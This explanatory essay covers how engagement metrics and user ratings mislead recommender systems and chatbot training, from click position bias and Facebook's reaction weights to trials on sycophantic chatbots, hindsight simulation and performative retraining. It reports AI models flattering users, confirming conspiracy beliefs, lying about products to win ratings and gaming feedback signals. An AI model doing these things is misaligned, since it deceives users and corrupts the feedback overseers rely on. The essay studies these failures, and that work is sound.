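In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. That could mean Google had put the better result first, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Separate judges then decided which result looked more relevant.

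When the better of the two results was listed first, students chose it 34 of the 36 times they clicked on just one of them. When it was listed second, they chose it only 9 times out of 24. These numbers are small, but the difference is large. If students had gone by relevance alone, the better result would have attracted the same share of clicks in either place. Researchers call the tendency to click on whatever is near the top "position bias".

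When the researchers reversed the order of the results on the page, students also clicked on less relevant ones. A click therefore shows only that a result looked like the best one available.

Joachims and colleagues got more reliable information by comparing clicked results with skipped ones. If someone clicked on the third result but not the second, the researchers counted this as a preference for the third, because people mostly read down the page and had probably seen both. These preferences matched the judges' in 81% of cases, while the judges agreed with one another in 90%. A side-by-side choice between two chatbot answers gives a similar relative judgement, but a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't. Users who trust a chatbot may also approve of a wrong answer, much as the students clicked on the worse result.

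### How a bug improved Bing's numbers

Microsoft's executives wanted its search engine, Bing, to gain a larger share of searches and earn more from each one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they needed, and they clicked on more ads because the poor results made the ads relatively more relevant.

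To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into

users × sessions per user × queries per session

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't show whether a version would attract more people. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a fall could mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

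Suppose someone uses a search engine for ten sessions a month, with two queries in each. A bug that makes them search 10% more in each session raises their total from 20 queries to 22. If they then take two of their ten sessions to another search engine, the total falls to 17.6. Counting queries in a short test would show only the increase.

Sessions per user is a good measure for search because people usually notice bad results and can easily switch to another search engine. It is less useful when people enjoy the fault. For example, the GPT-4o update that flattered users also made them more likely to return.

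### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

YouTube originally designed its suggestions to increase views, which favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to optimising for watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube said at the time that it wanted longer viewing sessions, and it took more watching as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

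YouTube later dropped that assumption. In a more recent account, it says that not all watch time is equal, and that it doesn't want viewers to regret the videos they watched. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model, much like a chatbot's reward model, to predict how they would have rated the video. It keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check the predictions, and because it keeps collecting answers, it may notice if the predictions get worse.

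The change didn't remove the older goal entirely. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was using two new metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

Optimising for satisfaction has limits too. Arab News reported concerns that the approach could trap people in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion, and YouTube accepts that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube relies on viewers to judge entertainment, but for news and information it also uses trained evaluators, who work much like annotators. They rate videos under published guidelines, with help from experts such as doctors, and a model extends their judgements to other videos. These judgements can override the signals from viewers.

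Meta also found that behaviour was a poor guide to people's interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asked people how well a video matched their interests, and weighted the answers to correct for who responded. When Meta's earlier rules identified something as a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

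In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents, staff also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

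Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. Facebook assigned 1 point to a like, 5 to a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 to a comment with at least five different words. It could multiply the total by 0.3 if the people interacting were strangers.

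Under this scale, 100 likes from strangers would be worth 100 × 1 × 0.3 = 30 points, while 20 angry significant comments from strangers would be worth 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180. Whether a comment was significant depended on its length, so an angry comment could count as much as a kind one.

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had also begun to post more outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Parties and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook, but the company's own researchers also found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

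In 2020, Facebook staff proposed a wider version of a fix that had reduced false content about health and civic matters. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't want to launch it if it materially reduced the company's metric for meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that metric partly to improve users' well-being, but was now protecting it when it seemed to conflict with their well-being.

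Facebook used to count each reaction emoji, including "angry", as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook set the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero in September 2020, after which users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

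Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises how Merrill and Oremus presented this story, and notes that engineers had to choose some weight for the new emoji. The criticism is fair, since the same weight applied to "love", which people used about 25 times as often as "angry". The rarity of angry reactions may explain why removing them had no visible effect on activity. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over ten weeks. A company can sometimes remove harmful content without losing engagement, but it may have to run a test to find out whether it can.

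### What Twitter users said they wanted

The documents from Facebook don't show whether users would have chosen the angrier posts for themselves. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

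The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. The engagement ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt somewhat angrier, but also slightly happier. They rated the ranking's tweets only 0.06 higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the extra time was weak evidence that people preferred what they saw, and for political tweets it was misleading.

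Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has its own bias, and a developer who relied on surveys could easily end up with a chatbot that agrees with everyone. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

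The study is better evidence about what people want to see than about lasting harm. It covered only one moment in time, and Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The study's third feed was also drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

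*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users' own behaviour is part of the problem. The study examined the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) and traced the mismatch between those feeds and the users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

### Why people use a product more than they want to

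Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could go wrong even if it cared only about its users. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item, such as a video, and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. The impulsive side takes over with probability p after each item and moves on to the next one, whatever the reflective side wants. The average session then contains

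1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items

where the first term is what the user wanted and the second is the excess. The average benefit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if this is negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
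| q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees only session length can't tell whether it has made its content more worthwhile or just harder to put down. Sessions of nine or ten items look similarly successful, but the user benefits ten times as much from one as from the other. If the company keeps making its content harder to put down (raising p), engagement climbs until the user suddenly leaves, which might baffle the company.

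Engagement can also rise because a task takes longer. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but v falls from 2 to 1.2, sessions double from five items to ten while the benefit drops from 5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over several messages would have the same effect.

Surveys can help here even if few people answer. If users say they wanted five items but typically consume nine, the excess is four, so p is 0.8. A company could also check whether changes that increase engagement tend to raise or lower satisfaction, and rely less on engagement where satisfaction falls.

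The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that the reflective side's wishes are the person's real ones, which people might dispute. Impulsive use isn't always bad in the model. In one version, content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, so a moderate amount of it leaves the user better off.

### How well the comparison fits chatbots

Chatbot developers have already repeated some of this history. GitHub stopped relying on accepted suggestions alone for much the same reason that YouTube stopped relying on clicks, and Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too early. In each case, a measure that seemed reasonable became less reliable once the company optimised it. Surveys would probably help with chatbots too, especially if developers asked people after they had tried the advice, though users who like a flattering answer may well give it five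 stars.

The particular harms of social media are less likely to carry over to chatbots. Much of the trouble at Facebook came from public posts that spread through reshares, whereas most chatbot conversations are private. Training on user feedback is also unlikely to teach a chatbot to make users angry at political opponents if it can please them by agreeing.

Chatbots also write their own content. Facebook could only choose among existing posts, and publishers had to work out that posts that provoked outrage reached more people. When a developer trains a chatbot on user reactions, the training algorithm searches directly for wording that users reward and can adapt it to each person. The same mistake could therefore happen faster and be harder to spot. However, the developer can train the chatbot to follow written rules, which Facebook couldn't do with the political parties that posted on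 its site.

Many people use chatbots for tasks that have an outcome, which makes search a better comparison than social media. If the developer can check that the task got done, it can penalise extra messages. Companion apps are closer to YouTube, since they often have no outcome to check.

How the company earns money also affects its incentives. With a flat subscription, extra messages use computing power and bring in no direct revenue, although the company still needs people to renew. With advertising, every extra message is another chance to show an ad. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would create an incentive to increase the time people spend with its chatbot, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, having attacked OpenAI's move into advertising in a Super Bowl commercial, as PPC Land's *Anthropic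 drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports. But the Bing bug supports its concern, and also suggests that ads can earn more when the answers beside them are worse.

Competition may limit this for now. *Ads, Incentives, and Destiny*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that advertising gives OpenAI the same incentive Facebook has to maximise engagement, but that chatbot users can still switch fairly easily. But avoiding ads wouldn't be enough. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update before it put ads in ChatGPT, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the company isn't trying to make money.

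## Whether satisfied users are better off later

People who like a chatbot's answers could still be worse off a month later, and a developer that trains on their reactions might never find out. Since 2025, researchers have run randomised trials that follow chatbot users for weeks. The results so far suggest that users' approval is a poor guide to their later well-being, but they rarely show that the answers people like do them serious harm.

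### A month of conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though some used it much less. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

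These assignments made little difference. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons aren't purely experimental, because the analysis adjusted for time spent, which the assignment affected, since people talked for longer with the voice versions.

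More worryingly, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT made heavy users lonely. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average falls in loneliness and socialising could have been due to the holidays or the season. It still shows that minutes of use would be a bad reward, since the people with the most minutes were doing worst.

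*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether approval predicts benefit, because it varied how appealing the chatbot was. The researchers found a direction in a Llama model's internal activations that affected its tone. Adding it made the model's replies warmer and more likely to encourage a relationship, while subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They then assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions, and each person talked to their version every weekday for four weeks.

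After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no different with the warm versions than with the cold ones. But with the warm versions, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

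First impressions therefore exaggerated how much people would like the warm versions later, but a developer that waited four weeks before asking would still have chosen a warm version, and its users would have been no healthier for it. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder about leaving it. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra such case for every 23 people, although the statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak.

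Advice can also be popular without helping. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, involving 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o about matters such as their health or career. Of those who discussed such problems, 75% said they followed the advice, but their well-being didn't improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. It's a lot to expect one conversation to change someone's well-being, so the willingness to follow the advice is the more important finding.

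Evidence from people who already use companion apps is no clearer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) argues that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other humans. But among people who kept using chatbots, neither companionship nor intensity of use had a statistically significant direct link with later well-being.

### Advice that takes the user's side

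User approval is harder to trust as a measure of sycophantic advice, because the advice could harm someone other than the person rating it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

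People who got the endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The effects on their judgement were larger, with willingness to repair the relationship falling by 21% and 28%.

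Training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to make users more stubborn. But the experiments measured intentions right after users got the advice, so nobody knows how many friendships it would have ended. In the experiment with real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise. Because the other chatbot actively disapproved, it's also hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

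Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided that last problem by including a neutral chatbot. In one single-conversation study with 1,099 people, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. This suggests that disapproval may account for some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

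Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people and their general mood was no different. The difference in satisfaction was small and on a secondary measure, but it ran opposite to the ratings, and asking users about the chatbot at any point during the trial would not have revealed it.

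### How Claude's users rate risky conversations

Anthropic has looked for the same conflict in real ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Claude sometimes confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily.

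The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers identified such cases from expressions of regret.

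These ratings are only suggestive, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. A conversation that could have misled someone may also have done them no harm. Still, the contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions makes sense, because someone who sends a message on the chatbot's advice and gets blocked finds out that the advice was bad, while someone who now believes a conspiracy theory thinks the chatbot helped them discover the truth.

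Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. A broader reward therefore seems to remove most of the bias in users' ratings, but doesn't push the model towards leaving decisions to the user.

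### Waiting for the outcome

Ratings can be misleading when users give them before knowing how the advice will turn out. A developer could wait and collect ratings afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing the simulated result.

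They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. The user needs a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which products have it. The benefit to the user is

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product without the feature
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they buy a suitable one

Suppose the user wants a television with 8K resolution, but none has it. If the assistant admits this, the user buys nothing and gets 0. Buying a television would be worth 0.8 to the user if it had 8K and −1 if it didn't. If the assistant lies and the user is 90% convinced, they might expect a benefit of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. They buy it and leave happy, but their real benefit is −1. An immediate rating rewards the lie because the assistant can influence what the user expects. A hindsight rating avoids this as long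 as the simulation uses the product's real features rather than the assistant's claims.

Liang and colleagues trained one Llama model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, both from a simulated user, and then tested them with 200 people:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
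| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that the two models would have scored about the same in an A/B test based on immediate ratings. The hindsight model also did better on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, although its training covered only shopping.

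The shopping task suits the method unusually well because a table lists the truth about every product and the consequences are immediate. A simulator's predictions about whether someone should leave their job would mostly be guesses. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on its claims. Their argument is right about lying, but training could still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator underestimates how often a supplement causes side effects, the assistant will learn to recommend the supplement too often.

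A developer could also wait for real outcomes. The options have quite different weaknesses:

| Target | Delay | Cost | Attribution to one answer | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | None | Extra computation | Easy | Give advice that the simulator wrongly expects to turn out well |
| Delayed survey | Days to months | Moderate, as many people won't reply | Hard, unless it asks about one decision | Flatter users who never discover the truth |
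| Task outcome | Minutes to weeks | Low for code, high if a person must check | Easy for short tasks | Exploit gaps in the check or avoid hard tasks |
| Retention | Weeks | Very low | Very hard | Make users dependent |

Task outcomes are the best of these measures when they are available, but many of the conversations where flattery does the most harm have no outcome to check.

Delayed surveys can cover those conversations, but they work much better for comparing versions of a chatbot than for rewarding individual answers. To detect a difference of d standard deviations reliably, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group. Ibrahim and colleagues found a fall in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which would take about 400 people per group to detect. If 100 answers had contributed equally to that fall, each would account for 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting the effect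 of one would take four million people per group. A large company could easily afford a trial with 400 people per group before every major release. The company could ask participants about their social life, sleep or debts as well as about the chatbot, and include people who had stopped using it.

Surveys about one decision are more practical as a reward. A chatbot could ask two weeks later whether the user had the difficult conversation with their boss, and how it went. But if the advice had convinced the user that their boss was persecuting them, they might take a bad meeting as confirmation. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had acted on false beliefs continued to express those beliefs rather than regret.

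Retention is the easiest target to measure, but it is also the worst one to train on. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to want AI companionship more, but their health did not improve. A fall in retention is still a useful warning, but a rise is ambiguous, just as longer sessions are in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

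### Who decides what is good for a user

OpenAI faced this question publicly in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, over further protests. OpenAI considered the newer models better, and the clinicians who rated answers about mental health had agreed. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is also many people.

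The protesters had a serious argument. Many said GPT-4o was better for their creative writing or more comforting when they were lonely, and they knew more about their own lives than OpenAI did. Adults can choose a blunt doctor or a gentle one, and may reasonably value comfort even if it doesn't raise their score on a well-being questionnaire. Distress at losing the model doesn't prove they were unhealthily dependent on it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 45% of participants became more attached to their chatbot and liked it more, about twice as many as became more attached but liked it less.

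A preference for GPT-4o wasn't evidence that it was safe, and some of its users couldn't judge whether it was. Letting users choose a style doesn't solve this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They chose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Participants chose after only three exchanges with each version, without being told about possible effects on their social lives, so it isn't clear what they would have chosen with that information.

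Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time users spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time is often a sign that the product worked. It also announced reminders to take breaks, and said that if a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through without giving an answer.

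This is a sensible default, but it is still a decision about what users should want. Someone who asks a direct question may be tired of weighing pros and cons, and someone with a violent partner may need to hear that they should leave. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that safety should come first in a crisis, and that choosing to defer to someone isn't harmful in itself. They also warn that a chatbot can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if the intent is good.

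OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of its users' interests either. The same post says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says the company's goals match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. That is often true, but the flattering GPT-4o update also made people more likely to return daily.

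A developer could leave more of the judgement to users by asking them in advance how they want to be treated. If a user asks for frank criticism of their business plans, for instance, the developer could reward the chatbot for giving it even when the user complains, and ask months later whether the user was glad of it. This approach respects people's own standards better than an instant thumbs-up or a company's theory of well-being, but it fails when the chatbot has changed the standards by which users judge it.

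## How a model changes the users it learns from

If a chatbot's answers change what users believe, ask and like, each new round of feedback partly reflects the previous model. Retraining on that feedback may then fail to correct the chatbot's mistakes, even if users keep reacting to them.

Predictions that affect what they predict are called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning. In its example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A developer that trains a chatbot on predicted approval can similarly change what users approve of, if flattering answers teach them to expect flattery.

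### Where repeated retraining ends up

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot every month to match its users' taste for agreement, and this taste equals 0.3 plus half the current model's agreeableness. If the first model has an agreeableness of 0, users' taste is 0.3, and the developer trains the second model to match. The second model raises their taste to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, the third to 0.525 and the fourth to 0.5625. Both taste and agreeableness settle at 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model ends up twice as agreeable as users wanted at the start.

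If the first model is far too agreeable, at 0.9, retraining brings it down to 0.75, then 0.675, and eventually to the same 0.6. So retraining corrects the first model's error but doesn't remove the model's influence on its users.

More generally, suppose users' taste is s + b × agreeableness, where s is their starting taste. If b is between 0 and 1, the model's agreeableness settles at s/(1 − b) after repeated retraining. With s = 0.3 and b = 0.9, that is 3, ten times the starting taste. If b is 1, agreeableness rises by 0.3 every round without settling, and if b is above 1, it rises faster and faster. In a real product, agreeableness presumably has a maximum, which the model would then reach.

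Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that results from its own deployment, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data resulting from that other model's deployment. In the example, 0.6 is both stable and optimal, as long as users' reactions are equally random whatever the model does. But the two can differ, because a model can also reduce its error by making people easier to predict.

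Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Say the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + t, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2t. The stable model has t = 0.25, so it predicts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model has t = 0.33. It predicts 83% when the true probability is only 77%, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A chatbot could likewise lower its error by pushing users towards predictable reactions. Neither kind of model is necessarily good for users. Retraining also can't be relied on to minimise error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable points converge on the model with the highest error.

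In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic. Hardt assumes that part of people's behaviour, such as their response to a video's quality, doesn't depend on the model, and proves that retraining can recover this part even when the model's influence is much stronger. The developer adds a penalty d for large predictions, which changes the settling point to s/(1 + d − b). In the example, a penalty of 0.5 gives 0.3/(1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.3, which is users' original taste.

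The developer has to know b to choose that penalty. Hardt shows that the developer can calculate it from two rounds of retraining. In the example, agreeableness rises by 0.3 in the first round and 0.15 in the second, so b is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. But this works only if nothing else changes users' tastes in the meantime, which is unlikely over several months.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives even if it inflates their scores. That depends on the model having the same influence for every alternative. Suppose users' own taste is 0.4 for honest answers and 0.3 for flattering ones, but the model's influence, b, is 0.2 for honesty and 0.5 for flattery. Retraining settles at taste/(1 − b), which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for honesty and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for flattery, so flattery overtakes honesty. Hardt's formulas allow for this. If users liked flattery before they used the chatbot,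 retraining will recover that too.

### Beliefs that return as evidence

The same loop could affect what people think is true. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of users who each gather noisy evidence about some quantity and tell a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the result as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. This makes them more confident, the chatbot learns from their more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

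Confidence in a false belief runs away if

number of users × the chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

is more than 1, where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. Above that threshold the group never converges on the truth, even though everyone keeps gathering evidence. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. With a million it would be 0.001, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. Nobody knows these numbers for a real chatbot, so the model is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast.

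Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model discussed four topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies consulted an authority that had learned its views from the group. On every topic, the copies' views ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies received no outside evidence that could have changed their views.

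Qiu and colleagues also looked for evidence from real users. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages across a year of WildChat conversations. The trend turned downwards after each of three switches to a new GPT version. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, variety fell on all six measures after a switch, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. People may also have started using the site for different things when the model changed. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, which seems right.

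There is better evidence for half of the loop, the model's effect on its users. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warmer versions of a chatbot became more interested in AI companionship. The researchers didn't then retrain the chatbot on those people's reactions, which they would have needed to do to observe a full cycle.

### Users who leave

Feedback can also change because some users leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 users want a model with an agreeableness of 0.8 and 40 want 0.2. A developer that trains one model for everyone sets its agreeableness at the average, 0.56. Suppose also that the share of each group that leaves every month equals the gap between the model's agreeableness and the level that group wants. In the first month, 24% of the users who like agreement and 36% of those who prefer frankness leave.

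The remaining users' average taste for agreement is 0.58, so the next model is more agreeable and drives away users who prefer frank answers faster. A month later the average is 0.62. The remaining users are better served on average, so satisfaction scores rise while the product loses users.

Hardt proves that a changing mix of cases does no harm as long as every kind of case stays in the data and the model can learn a separate prediction for each. The chatbot in this example fails the second condition because it has one style for everyone. If it could identify which users wanted frankness, it could keep both groups. But once all the users who wanted frankness had left, it would have no feedback from which to learn their preferences.

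There is little direct evidence of how much this happens with chatbots. Some common measures would hide it. Meta's measure of engagement per active user, for example, could rise only because lukewarm users had left.

### Model-written text as training data

Some of the data a developer collects from users was written by the model itself. Programmers leave code the model suggested in their files, and people paste chatbot answers into documents that end up on the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training successive generations of models on such text makes them degenerate.

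According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the main cause of model collapse is a gradual loss of information about the real data. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample might never use the phrase, and then later models could not learn it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, using each model to write new stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse, and after eight rounds one model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the originals, the models didn't get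 worse. A training set of the same size but written entirely by models didn't prevent the decline, so the benefit came from keeping the original stories.

They also proved this for simple linear models. If the data accumulates, the errors added in successive rounds shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. If new data replaces old, every round adds as much error as the first.

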